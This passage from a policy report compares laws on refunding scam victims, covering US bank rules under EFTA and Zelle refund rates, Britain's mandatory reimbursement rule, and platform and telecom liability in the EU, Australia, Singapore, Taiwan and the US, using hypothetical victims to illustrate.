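A liable bank may also refuse customers who look risky. If an account earns $60 a year and its holder has a 1% chance of needing a $1,000 refund, the expected cost is $10 and the bank keeps the customer. If the chance is 8%, the expected cost is $80 and the bank has a reason to close the account. People who have already fallen for a scam could be among the first to lose their accounts.

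The law should encourage banks to turn away money mules, but they may also turn away honest newcomers. Some of Frontier Economics' interviewees feared that British firms would stop serving riskier customers. The evaluation found no clear evidence of serious harm to the market in the first year, though that may be too soon to tell.

Lawmakers could require banks to offer basic accounts, or have all banks pay into a common fund for refunds. With a fund, a bank would save little by rejecting risky customers, but also little by preventing scams. Charging a bank more when its customers lost more than similar customers at other banks would restore some of the incentive to prevent scams. Regulators would need data on customers' risk to set these charges fairly, and a bank that served many people like Rosa could still pay too much if the data missed what made them vulnerable.

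## Bank liability: who is reimbursed in the United States and Britain

Federal law does not require Diane's bank in Ohio to repay any of the $27,900 she lost. If she had lived in Britain and sent the same sum to another British account, she would probably have got nearly all of it back. Banks in both countries must refund most unauthorized payments, but the rules differ for payments that a scammer persuades the customer to make.

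### The American rule depends on who made the payment

The CFPB applies the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) of 1978 through Regulation E, which covers debit cards, cash machines, most electronic bank transfers and payment apps such as Zelle. According to the CFPB's *Banks’ responsibility for scams*, a customer who promptly reports an unauthorized transfer loses at most $50. Waiting more than two business days after discovering the theft of a card or code can raise the limit to $500. A customer who waits more than 60 days after receiving a bank statement to report a theft may have no protection against later ones.

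An unauthorized transfer is one that somebody other than the customer starts without actual authority and that does not benefit the customer. Under the official interpretation of Regulation E, this includes transfers by a criminal who tricked the customer into giving up access to the account, according to the National Law Review's *Fraud Exception to Unauthorized Electronic Transfers Under the Electronic Funds Transfer Act*. Giving up a one-time code sent to a phone can count, because the rules cover any "card, code, or other means of access", a definition quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. Customers keep the $50 limit on their liability even if they were careless, for example by writing a PIN on the card.

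Diane's rights therefore depend on who sent the money and how:

| | Ordinary electronic transfer, such as Zelle | Wire transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel sends it after tricking Diane into giving him her code | Bank must refund all but $50 at most | Courts disagree |
| Diane sends it because Daniel persuaded her to | No refund required | No refund required |

One scam can include both kinds of payment. In a Maine case described in Orrick's *District court narrows consumer’s fraud claims against credit union* (2026), a fraudster persuaded a woman to install remote-access software and then moved money between her home-equity credit line, savings and checking accounts. Later the fraudster talked her into depositing cash herself. In January 2026 the judge dismissed some of her claims against the credit union and let others continue.

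Payments by a customer's own AI agent, a program that can shop or pay bills by itself, are harder to classify as authorized or unauthorized. Suppose Rosa gives an agent her bank login and asks it to buy a used refrigerator, and a fake shop tricks the agent into sending $600. Rosa never approved that payment, but she gave the agent access. Regulation E generally treats payments by a person to whom the customer gave access as authorized until the customer tells the bank otherwise, even if that person ignores instructions. A bank could argue that the same rule covers software, while Rosa could argue that the scammer gained access by fraud. Major banks are trying to keep AI agents out of customers' accounts, and lawyers expect the disputes to reach court, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

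### The fight over wire transfers

EFTA exempts bank wire transfers. They fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, state law designed mainly for payments between businesses, which gives consumers less protection. When Congress wrote the exemption, few consumers could send a wire without visiting a branch, but now a criminal with a stolen password can send one from a phone.

New York's attorney general sued Citibank for refusing to refund customers whose accounts scammers had emptied this way. New York argues that EFTA covers the first part of an online wire, when the bank takes money from the customer's account, and exempts the second, when the bank sends that money to another bank. Citibank argues that the exemption covers the whole transaction. A federal judge sided with New York on this point in January 2025, and an appeals court agreed that September to review the decision,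 according to Orrick's *Second Circuit to review whether EFTA covers online wire transfers* (2025).

A federal court in California took Citibank's view in *Jung v. Discover Bank* and dismissed an EFTA claim over a $110,000 wire, as Manatt's *Federal Courts Split on Whether the Electronic Funds Transfer Act Applies* describes. *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (Perera, 2026) reported that the judges "seemed responsive" to Citibank when the New York appeal was argued in April 2026, although judges' questions are a weak guide to how they will rule.

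The American Bankers Association supported Citibank and warned that banks facing this liability might limit online wires, charge more for them or stop offering them (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). This is a forecast from an interested party, not evidence that banks pass the cost on to customers. It is plausible for wires, though, because one $50,000 refund would equal the fees on more than 1,600 transfers at $30 each.

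Singleton (2026) makes a broader objection in *Be Wary of Making Banks Liable Without Fault for Scams*, a November article for the libertarian Cato Institute about a recent EFTA case. The case is about whether a bank that did nothing wrong must cover the loss when a scammer tricks a customer into giving access to an account. Singleton argues that consumer protection law should target bad actors. But EFTA has for decades made banks cover losses from stolen cards and codes even when they were not at fault, and debit cards remain available. The objection is stronger for payments that customers make themselves, since a bank has fewer ways to detect those.

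A win for New York would help people whose accounts scammers drain by wire. It would not help Diane, who ordered her own wires.

### What Zelle users got back

Zelle shows how American banks treat scam victims when the law leaves refunds up to them. Seven large banks own the service, which handled $806 billion in payments in 2023 and had 120 million consumer and small-business accounts, according to *Opening Statement of Ranking Member Ron Johnson* (2024). Payments arrive almost at once, so a bank has little time to call one back.

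*A Fast and Easy Way to Lose Money* (2024), by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined the three largest owners of Zelle's operator: JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. The subcommittee's chairman told WMAR, a Baltimore television station, that the three banks repaid scam victims only 12% of the time in 2023. Over three years they rejected more than half a billion dollars in scam disputes. In 2020 JPMorgan repaid three of 41,390 scam disputes, according to *The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations releases new staff report on Zelle*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. Zelle's operator began requiring banks to refund some impostor scams in mid-2023, which may be one reason the 2023 rate was higher.

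The results for unauthorized fraud are more surprising, because EFTA requires banks to refund it. When customers reported such fraud, the three banks repaid them 62% of the time in 2019 but only 38% in 2023. From 2021 to 2023 they left more than $100 million a year in these disputes unpaid.

A bank can refuse a claim without breaking the law, since the customer may have sent the payment and then reported it as unauthorized, or may have been lying. But the law did not change between 2019 and 2023, so either the banks became stricter or the disputes became weaker. The percentages alone are not enough to tell which. An outside reviewer could find out by examining a random sample of the rejected claims.

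The banking industry replies that 99.98% of Zelle payments are never reported as fraud or a scam, a figure the ABA Banking Journal (2026) repeats. At that rate, one payment in 5,000 is reported, and someone who makes 100 payments a year has about a 2% chance of reporting at least one of them. The figure does not measure how often banks reimburse customers who report a problem.

The CFPB sued Zelle's operator and three banks, accusing them of failures that cost consumers $870 million, according to Rust (2026) of the Consumer Federation of America. The agency dropped the case in 2025. The Consumer Choice Center supported that decision in *CFPB is right to drop its lawsuit against Zelle*, arguing that the government should punish scammers instead of the platform. New York then sued the operator, accusing it of enabling more than $1 billion in scams. In July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the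 suit (Pape 2026, *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit*).

Gallup's survey, which was not limited to Zelle, suggests a similar pattern. Victims recovered nothing in 66% of scams, and they had sent the money themselves in 49%. Even if nobody in that 49% got anything back, victims in another 17% of scams recovered nothing although they had not sent the money. That is at least a third of the other 51%. EFTA may have entitled many of these people to a refund, although some lost money by wire or never asked for one.

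Low expectations may discourage people from reporting scams. Among respondents who described a scam that nobody reported, 75% said the victim did not think reporting would help recover the money. Only 34% of those who reported a scam to a bank were satisfied with the outcome, compared with 19% of those who reported one to a payment app.

### Suing the bank for missing the signs

Victims whom EFTA does not protect can still sue a bank for negligence. Jeffrey Maas, a 76-year-old customer of PNC Bank, lost $390,000 in a scam that began with a fake antivirus bill and involved gold coins. PNC says it had no obligation to intervene, but a state judge let Maas's lawsuit proceed (Place, 2026, *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?*). The ruling did not decide whether PNC owes Maas money.

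Other victims have lost at the same stage. Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit* reports that a federal judge in New York dismissed a Texas man's suit against Citibank over a romance scam that took nearly $4 million from family trusts. He too accused the bank of ignoring warning signs.

FinCEN's warnings may strengthen such claims. The federal law that requires banks to watch for money laundering does not let customers sue over violations. But victims can argue that a bank was negligent, or knew about the fraud, if it ignored obvious signs FinCEN had described, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert (2026). Diane could point out that her payments rose from $500 to $18,000 and went to a company she had never paid before. Her bank could reply that many honest customers make such payments when they start investing.

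Recovering money from the receiving bank is even harder, because the victim is usually not its customer. An Illinois appeals court held that Fifth Third Bank owed a duty of care to a noncustomer. The bankers' association has asked the state's supreme court to reverse that ruling, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files amicus brief urging Illinois supreme court to adopt no-duty rule* (2026).

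Federal courts have limited when fraud victims can recover money from the bank that received it. Studco, a building-supplies company, sent payments to a scammer's account at a credit union, although the name on the orders did not match the account holder's. According to the legal network ALFA International, the trial judge held the credit union liable because it had no reasonable routine for monitoring its own fraud alerts and because the account was new, with a small opening balance followed by several very large deposits. An appeals court reversed the decision because the credit union did not actually know about the mismatch. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2025, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling* (2025). A test of actual knowledge discourages receiving banks from checking names, since checking exposes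 them to a risk of liability they could otherwise avoid.

Lawsuits also favor people who have lost a lot. A lawyer may take a $390,000 claim for a share of the proceeds, but hardly any lawyer would take a claim of a few hundred dollars.

### Why Congress has left scam losses with victims

Congress could remove the distinction between the two rows of Diane's table by changing the definition of an unauthorized transfer. Two bills introduced in 2024, H.R. 9303 and S. 4943, would have counted a transfer as unauthorized if fraud induced the customer to make it, but neither became law. Consumer advocates still want this change, and the National Consumer Law Center's *Strategies to Prevent Payment Fraud* (2025) puts it first among the gaps in EFTA that Congress should close.

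A July 2026 plan from the Republican majority on the House Financial Services Committee would let banks wait longer before making deposited funds available, but would not shift losses from authorized payment scams to banks (Pape, 2026, *GOP fraud plan*).

Slower access to deposits could stop some thefts. The mule in Diane's case moved her money to an exchange within an hour, and if the receiving bank had held it for two days, her own bank might have recovered it. But she didn't realize she had been scammed until weeks after the first payment, so a two-day hold could have saved only the last of her payments. Holds also hurt honest customers, since someone who lives from paycheck to paycheck may have to borrow or pay a late fee if a deposit takes two extra days to clear. And a bank that owed nothing for scams would have no direct financial reason to use its new powers well.

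### How the British rule works

Britain first relied on a voluntary code, which most large banks followed from 2019. They refunded many scam victims under it but applied it very differently. In 2022 the share of scam losses repaid ranged from about 10% to 91% across the 14 largest banking groups, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR).

The PSR made refunds compulsory for payments made on or after October 7, 2024. The main terms are:

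- Payments covered: transfers in pounds between British accounts through Faster Payments, the system for instant transfers, or CHAPS, which people often use to buy a house.
- Customers covered: individuals, very small businesses and small charities.
- Cap: £85,000 for each claim.
- Split: the sending bank refunds the victim and then collects half the money from the receiving bank.
- Excess: the bank may hold back up to £100 per claim, and some banks choose not to.
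- Timing: the victim has 13 months to claim, and the bank has five business days to pay, or up to 35 if it needs more information.
- Exceptions: the bank can refuse a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent.

A bank cannot apply the excess or the gross-negligence exception to a vulnerable customer. Customers count as vulnerable if their circumstances, such as illness or a recent bereavement, left them less able to protect themselves from the particular scam.

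If Diane had lost £27,900 this way, her bank could have deducted £100 and would have owed her £27,800. The receiving bank would have had to pay half of that, £13,900, even if it did not know its customer was a mule. It would therefore have had a reason to look more closely at a new account with large incoming payments. American law gave the credit union in the Studco case no comparable reason.

The cap affects few people. The PSR had planned to set it at £415,000 but lowered it to £85,000 shortly before the rule took effect, after finding that only 411 of more than 250,000 scam cases in 2023 involved losses above that amount.

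The excess matters more to people with small losses. It takes less than 0.4% of Diane's refund but 40% of a £250 claim, and someone who loses £90 may get nothing. Cheap AI conversation could make such small sums worth stealing. A bank can waive the excess and must do so for a vulnerable customer, but having little money does not by itself make someone vulnerable under the rule.

In Britain, a careless customer can still get a refund, because the bank has to prove gross negligence. This means showing that the customer's conduct fell very far below what a reasonable person would do. Ignoring a specific warning from the bank or the police, or refusing to answer reasonable questions about the claim, can meet that standard if the failure is serious enough. *Shared Liability*, a paper from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, understates this protection by summarizing the rule as covering customers who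 have not acted negligently.

It also matters who holds the money during such a dispute. In October 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union settled this for unauthorized fraud in the EU in *Payment services* (2026). A Polish woman had lost about €700 after entering her banking details on a fake website, and her bank refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent. The court ruled that a bank must refund the money first, unless it suspects the customer of fraud and reports this to the authorities. The bank can then try to recover the money by proving gross negligence. Under Britain's rule for authorized scams, the bank can investigate before it pays, and a wait of 35 business days could cause someone with Rosa's savings to miss the rent.

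The rule also excludes transfers abroad, cash, checks and cards, though cards have their own refund systems. It does not cover money that a customer moves to another account they control, either. If Daniel had persuaded Diane to open an account at a cryptocurrency exchange, transfer her savings there and send him the coins, neither bank would have owed her a refund. A copy of the British rule could therefore miss a large share of American losses, because cryptocurrency was involved in more than half of the dollar losses reported to the FBI.

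### How much money came back

UK Finance's annual reports give totals for authorized payment scams before and after the rule took effect. The rule was in force for less than three months of 2024.

| Year | Cases | Losses | Returned to victims | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 232,429 | £459.7 million | £287.3 million | 62% |
| 2024 | 185,733 | £450.7 million | £267.1 million | 59% |
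| 2025 | 248,070 | £576.4 million | £354.3 million | 61% |

The 2023 and 2024 figures are the ones UK Finance first published, so later corrections or changes in which firms supply data could affect the comparison.

The share of losses returned hardly changed, even though the rule made refunds compulsory. This is partly because most large banks were already giving refunds under the voluntary code, and partly because UK Finance's figures include scams the rule doesn't cover. For claims under the rule, the PSR found that firms repaid 88% of the money lost in the first nine months.

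Those two percentages allow a rough estimate of the losses outside the rule. If every pound returned in 2025 had gone to victims with claims under the rule, and firms had repaid 88% of those victims' losses, the losses under the rule would have been about £403 million. That leaves at least £174 million, or 30% of the total, outside it. The real amount is probably larger, because banks also return some money when the rule doesn't require it.

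The rule probably helped victims most at banks that had refunded little under the voluntary code. Banks now repay an average of 88% of eligible losses, so a large bank could still be repaying only 10% only if its customers account for a small share of those losses. Before the rule, a victim's chance of a refund depended heavily on which bank they had chosen years earlier, probably without thinking about scams.

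British victims are reimbursed much more than the Zelle users in the Senate investigation, but the 61% and the 12% are not directly comparable. The British figure is a share of money lost across many kinds of transfer, while the Zelle figure covers scam disputes at three banks. Still, the gap is so large that differences in measurement probably don't explain all of it.

### Carelessness, false claims and new routes for scammers

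If refunds created moral hazard by making people careless, cases should have risen after October 2024. Cases were 34% higher in 2025 than in 2024, but only 7% higher than in 2023, because 2024 was an unusually low year. The 34% rise is therefore only limited evidence of moral hazard. Refunds also give victims more reason to report losses to their bank, so reported cases could rise even if no more people were scammed.

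The PSR saw no sign that consumers had become significantly more careless in the first 18 months, but most had not heard of the rule, and moral hazard could grow as more people learn about refunds. Claims that firms rejected as false have involved very little money so far.

Scammers may have switched to unauthorized fraud, for instance by tricking people into revealing card details. UK Finance counted 3.81 million cases of unauthorized fraud in 2025, 22% more than the 3.13 million it reported for 2024. But cases had already risen by 14% in 2024, and most of that year came before the new rule. Total losses from unauthorized fraud also fell slightly in 2025, from £722 million to £703 million. These figures are compatible with some switching, but they aren't evidence that scammers moved large sums from one kind of fraud to the other.

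A switch to cryptocurrency or foreign accounts would be harder to see. A customer's transfer to an exchange looks like an ordinary investment, and the theft happens later, outside the banking system. Some victims may never tell their bank, because they know it sent the money where they asked. UK Finance's totals could then fall even if people lost just as much.

A separate law that took effect on October 30, 2024 lets banks hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual while they investigate. The compulsory refunds give them a reason to use this power. Delays burden honest customers, but delaying a scam payment gives the victim time to talk to someone other than the scammer. The public could judge whether banks delay the right payments only if the regulator published how many of the delayed payments turned out to be scams.

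There is little evidence on closed accounts. Frontier Economics found no clear sign of serious harm in the first year, but customers whom banks turned away would not appear in refund statistics and may not know why they were turned away.

### What refunds could cost other customers

Most British firms seem to have absorbed the cost of refunds in the first year, and the sums are small for a whole banking system. If banks had passed on all £354.3 million returned in 2025 to Britain's roughly 55 million adults, each adult would have paid about £6.40. Some of the refunds came from money that banks froze before scammers could move it, so those refunds cost the banks little.

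American banks could face a much larger bill than British banks. Gallup's estimate of $68 billion in scam losses comes to about $255 for each American adult, roughly 30 times the cost per person in Britain. The comparison exaggerates the difference because Gallup's estimate includes unreported losses, payments that no bank handled and unauthorized transfers that banks must already refund. Better checks by liable banks could also prevent some of the losses. But even a quarter of the $255 would be about $64 a year for each adult, enough for customers to notice if banks charged it as a flat fee.

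The British record is therefore not enough to predict whether American banks would raise fees or withdraw services. It does show that a banking system can refund most eligible losses for a year without obvious disruption when those losses are modest.

### What changed at the same time

Comparing 2025 with 2023 cannot isolate the effect of compulsory refunds. In October 2024, the same month the refund rule took effect, banks also gained the power to delay payments for longer, and hundreds more firms had to start checking that the name on a payment matched the account holder's. Banks had known since 2023 that the rule was coming, so they made some of their improvements before it took effect. Scammers were also gaining access to better AI during this period.

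There were 248,070 cases in 2025, but the rule's effect depends on how many there would have been without it, which nobody observed. If cases would otherwise have risen to 300,000, the rule and the other changes prevented about 52,000. If cases would have stayed at 230,000, the changes coincided with about 18,000 extra.

Comparing firms could provide better evidence. Firms that never joined the voluntary code had to change much more in October 2024 than those that were already refunding most victims. If liability makes banks prevent scams, losses should have fallen more at firms outside the code than at the others. Researchers would still have to allow for differences in customers, because many newer payment firms serve younger people who do most of their banking on their phones.

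Researchers could use the optional excess to test for moral hazard, because some banks deduct £100 from a refund and others deduct nothing. They could compare the two groups on losses of over £1,000, which most victims would report in either case. If such losses became more common at the banks that waive the excess, particularly among customers who knew about the waiver, that would be evidence that refunds make people less careful. A £100 difference is too small to show how customers would behave if they had to bear the whole loss.

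## Platform and telecom liability: Europe, Australia, Singapore and the United States

The scammers paid the social network that showed Diane the fake investor's advert, but under American law the network probably owes her nothing. Even under Britain's refund rule, only the two banks pay. Yet older Americans report losing more to scams that start on social media than to scams that start any other way. Several governments have put duties on platforms and telecom companies, but few of the new laws compensate victims.

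### What scam adverts earn

In November 2025, Reuters described internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp (reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. This included adverts for illegal casinos and banned medical products, so scams alone would bring in less. A narrower internal estimate put revenue from adverts with clear signs of fraud at about $7 billion a year.

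Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. According to the documents, the company banned an advertiser only if that estimate was at least 95%. Likely scammers below the threshold could keep advertising but had to pay more to win Meta's ad auctions. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the higher prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests they reduced scam reports and slightly reduced revenue.

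The documents also show that Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam adverts. The riskiest adverts earned it $7 billion a year, enough to cover those fines in about seven weeks. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to cost the company more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. That is roughly 4% of what the riskiest adverts earned in six months, and revenue lost from honest adverts blocked by mistake also counted towards the limit.

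Stone said the documents gave "a selective view" of the company's approach. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", because it counted many legitimate adverts, but declined to provide a corrected figure. He also said the 0.15% was not a hard limit and user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

Even if the 10% figure is much too high, the documents suggest that Meta could have removed more of these adverts. In 2024 about 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in half a year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary.

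Meta's services also dominate one ranking of the platforms that people associate with scams, with Facebook at 57%, Instagram at 22% and WhatsApp at 8%. Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Estimated to Lose $119 Billion Annually to Online Scams* (2026) takes these figures from the Better Business Bureau. Facebook has far more users than most of its rivals, and the percentages are not adjusted for that, so they are better evidence of where people meet scammers than of which company is most careless.

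### The European Union: platforms repay the bank

Under the EU's proposed Payment Services Regulation, a platform may have to repay a bank that has refunded a scam victim. The Council of the EU, which represents the 27 governments, adopted its position on October 29, 2026, with no votes against (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved the text on December 1, and the full Parliament is due to vote on December 14, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Most of the rules apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so victims are unlikely to benefit before late 2028.

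Under the agreed text published by the Council of the EU (2026), a bank must refund the full amount if a scammer posed as that bank, used a channel that appeared to belong to it, and manipulated a consumer into paying. The customer must tell the bank promptly and report the scam to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal, and it can refuse only if it proves fraud or gross negligence by the customer.

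There is no cap or excess, which helps people with small losses more than the British rule does, but having to file a police report may deter some of them.

Once the bank has refunded a customer, it can reclaim the money from a company that hosted the scam content, such as a social network. The host owes nothing if it did not know about the illegal content, or if it acted quickly once it knew. Suppose scammers run a fake customer-service page for a bank on a social network, and the bank owes refunds to 15 customers who lost €2,000 each. Ten sent their money before anyone reported the page. The other five sent theirs in the week after the bank reported it, while the network left it up. The bank refunds €30,000 and can try to recover €10,000 from the network.

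In the earlier theoretical example, the risk of having to repay the bank gave the platform a reason to check adverts before showing them, whereas the EU rule mainly gives platforms a reason to respond to complaints. This may work poorly against scammers with AI, who can replace a deleted page with a newly written one for a few cents. If the platform doesn't know about the new page, the bank has to find and report that one too.

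René Repasi, who led Parliament's talks on the regulation, called this "a win for the Parliament" (European Parliament, *Payment services deal*). But the negotiators had discussed and dropped broader liability for platforms and telecom companies, according to the law firm Freshfields' *PSD3/PSR* (2026).

#### What Diane would get in Europe

Diane could not use the impersonation rule, because Daniel posed as a friend. The Portugal Brief notes that the rule also leaves out scammers who pose as relatives, police officers, couriers or investment advisers. A bank can recover from a host only the refunds it made for unauthorized payments and for payments to someone posing as the bank, so the network that ran the advert would owe Diane's bank nothing, even if it had ignored repeated warnings.

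Diane might still get money from the banks. The regulation requires both the sending and the receiving bank to monitor payments for fraud, and her bank would have to refund her unless it could prove that both did. The receiving bank must also send money back when the signs of fraud are "clear and incontrovertible", and if it doesn't, an honest customer cannot be made to bear the loss. These provisions cover more kinds of scam than the impersonation rule. But a bank could prove that it ran checks even if they were weak, and few signs of fraud are incontrovertible. Courts will have to decide how much these provisions help victims like her.

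The regulation may also make some victims of unauthorized fraud wait longer for refunds. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that, under current law, a bank must refund them by the end of the next business day and can contest the refund on grounds of gross negligence only afterwards. Under the new text, a bank with objective reasons to suspect gross negligence can withhold the refund for up to 15 business days while it investigates.

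#### Duties without refunds

Other parts of the regulation are meant to stop scams before anyone pays. Very large platforms and search engines will have to ask anyone advertising a financial service for proof of authorization, make their best efforts to check it, and refuse the advert if they receive none. *More protection when making payments*, a summary by the European consumer organization BEUC, describes this duty as applying to hosting companies in general, but the regulation limits it to the largest ones. This check could have blocked the advert for Diane's trading club, unless the scammers had disguised the club as a free course or a chat group.

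Telecom companies must take measures to detect and prevent impersonation fraud on their networks, including calls with faked numbers. The article that creates this duty does not give victims or banks a right to repayment.

The EU has no results yet, but the regulation should produce better data than most countries have. Banks will have to report the number and value of refunds they pay and refuse, with reasons, and two EU authorities will publish the totals every year.

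### The Commission's case against Meta

The EU can already fine platforms under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest ones to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced its provisional view that Meta had broken this law. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of deceptive adverts that users in the EU had seen billions of times.

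The Commission's complaint is mainly about Meta's precautions. It found that Meta had not properly assessed known tactics, such as AI-generated videos of public figures appearing to recommend an investment, which is how Diane's scam began. It also accused Meta of failing to detect fake accounts that posted scam adverts in large numbers, and of giving users poor tools for reporting them. Its suggested remedies include checking who is behind each advert and exchanging warnings with banks.

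Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The company said it had removed 159 million scam adverts and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year. These figures do not show how many scam adverts got through, and removals also rise when scammers post more.

Meta can still reply before the Commission decides. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual revenue, or more than $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue of over $200 billion. Meta's 2024 estimate of its yearly income from the riskiest adverts was below that maximum but above the $1 billion it had expected to pay. A fine near the maximum could make it less worthwhile for Meta to keep doubtful advertisers, but none of it would go to people who lost money.

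### Australia: duties for three industries

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework gives banks, telecom companies and certain digital platforms the same basic duty to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, disrupt, respond to and report scams. A company that fails to do so can be fined up to A$50 million for each breach, according to Gupta (2026) in *Banks, telcos and digital platforms are now legally accountable for scam prevention*.

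Australia's Scams Prevention Framework took effect on July 1, 2026, but press reports from that week disagree about which industries it already binds. Gupta writes that banks, telecom companies and platforms all have legal duties from that date. Libatique (2026), in *Scams Prevention Framework applications open for AFCA membership*, describes a staged start, with banks first and telecom companies and platforms later. If Libatique is right, an Australian who lost money in July through a scam advert on social media could have a claim against a bank but not yet against the platform.

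A victim must first complain to the company. If that fails, the victim can go to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), an ombudsman that already handles disputes with banks. AFCA decides whether the company met its duties and, if it did not, can award compensation up to a limit.

Australia's approach is closer to a negligence rule than to Britain's refunds. If Diane lived in Australia, she could complain about her bank, her phone company and the social network, and still receive nothing if all three had taken reasonable steps. She would also know little about those steps, because the companies hold the records of advert checks and payment alerts. Independent Australia's *Australia lags behind on scam victim reimbursement*, an opinion article, criticizes the country for leaving many victims to bear the loss.

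The Australian approach has one advantage over rules that work only through banks. Someone who paid with gift cards or cash has no bank transfer to dispute, but may be able to complain about the platform that carried the advert. This could matter most to people without bank accounts. But a two-stage complaint takes time and persistence.

It is too early to measure the framework's effect. Australians lost A$2.18 billion to scams in 2025, more than in 2024 but about 30% less than the peak of A$3.1 billion in 2022. Both the fall and the later rise came before the framework took effect, so a drop in 2027 would not by itself show that the framework had worked.

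### Singapore: the bank pays first, then the telecom company

Singapore's financial and telecom regulators introduced the Shared Responsibility Framework on December 16, 2024. It gives telecom companies a share of the liability for phishing scams in which a scammer impersonates a real business or public body, tricks a customer into entering account details on a fake website or app, and uses those details to take the customer's money.

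The framework requires banks, among other things, to block risky transactions for 12 hours after someone activates a new digital security token, alert customers to payments in real time, and offer a way to freeze an account at any hour. Telecom companies must reject text messages that show a sender's name unless they come from an approved distributor, and must filter out messages that contain known phishing links.

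Whoever broke a duty pays, in a fixed order:

1. If the bank failed in any of its duties, it bears the whole loss.
2. If the bank met its duties but the telecom company did not, the telecom company bears the whole loss.
3. If both met their duties, the customer bears the whole loss.

If a customer loses S$3,000 after following a link in a text message impersonating the post office, and the bank sent no payment alerts, the bank repays the full loss, even if the phone company also let through a message it should have blocked. The phone company pays only if the bank did everything right. This weakens the phone company's incentive to block scam messages, because when banks often fall short of their duties, it pays little for its own failures. But the order of liability is simple, and the customer does not have to prove which failure caused the loss.

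The framework shares a drawback that Shavell identified in negligence rules, because a bank that meets every listed duty gains little from adding other safeguards. If the bank has met those duties, the customer bears the whole loss, however careful they were.

The framework's biggest limitation is its narrow coverage. It excludes transfers that victims make themselves, so Diane would get nothing. The same rule excludes romance scams, fake jobs and most online shopping scams. According to the Singapore police, victims made the transfer themselves in more than four out of five scam cases in 2024. The framework also doesn't cover cases in which a scammer takes over a phone with malicious software or gets the customer's details in an ordinary phone call.

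Singapore's list of companies that pay does not include social networks or messaging services. It regulates them through a separate criminal law, which lets the police order a platform to take particular measures. In September 2025 the police ordered Meta to act against Facebook accounts and adverts that impersonated officials, or face a fine of up to S$1 million. As in the EU's case against Meta, a fine would go to the state.

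Scam losses reported to the Singapore police fell by about 13% in the first half of 2025, to S$456 million, compared with the same period of 2024. The fall is little evidence of the framework's effect, because the framework does not cover most of the scams in the total. A better measure would be the number of claims under the framework and how often the bank, the telecom company or the customer bore the loss.

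### Taiwan: names on adverts

Taiwan concentrated on adverts, with a 2024 law that requires large platforms to verify who places and pays for an advert, show those names to users, and remove fraudulent adverts soon after the authorities report them. A platform that breaks these rules can be fined and may also have to compensate victims jointly with the scammer. Because scammers are hard to find, the platform could end up paying the whole amount, but the victim would have to bring a claim and prove it. The first fine against Meta, in May 2025, was only about US$33,000.

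In a later article on Meta's documents, Reuters reported that scam adverts in Taiwan fell steeply after Meta began verifying advertisers there. But Meta's system showed some of the blocked adverts to users in other countries. A verification rule in one country may therefore protect its residents partly by shifting scam adverts to its neighbors, and comparing that country with those neighbors would exaggerate the rule's benefit. If many countries required verification, scammers would have fewer countries to target.

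### The United States: Section 230

In the United States, by contrast, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online platform as the publisher or speaker of content that someone else provided. A person can sue a newspaper for printing a libelous letter but usually cannot sue a website for hosting the same words in a user's post. Congress wanted websites to be able to host and moderate users' posts without risking a lawsuit over each one.

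Courts have generally also applied this protection to paid adverts, because the advertiser supplies the content. If Diane sued the social network for negligently showing her a scam advert, the network would argue that she was treating it as the advert's publisher. She would probably lose before any court examined what checks the network had made.

Two federal rulings from June 2024, both in cases against Meta, show possible ways around Section 230's protection. In the first, *Calise v. Meta*, two people said sellers had cheated them on goods they bought through Facebook adverts. An appeals court in California agreed that Section 230 barred their negligence and unfair-competition claims. But it allowed the claim that Meta had broken a promise in its terms of service to act against harmful adverts, because that duty came from the contract and not from Meta's role as a publisher.

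Such claims suit people with small losses, because lawyers can combine thousands of claims in a class action. But a company can weaken the claims against it by promising less. The ruling may therefore leave a platform that makes no commitment about scams better off than one that makes a commitment and only partly keeps it.

In the other case, Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over fake investment adverts that used his face. Section 230 does not protect content that a platform helps to create, and Forrest argued that Meta's advertising tools had contributed to the adverts. The judge refused to dismiss the suit at that stage because the facts about the tools were disputed. Forrest's argument could become stronger as platforms offer advertisers AI tools that write text and generate pictures. A network that had generated the investor's face in Diane's advert would find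 it harder to argue that somebody else had provided the image.

US federal rules require phone companies to verify caller numbers and act against illegal automated calls, but the rules do not entitle a scam victim to a refund from the company that carried the call.

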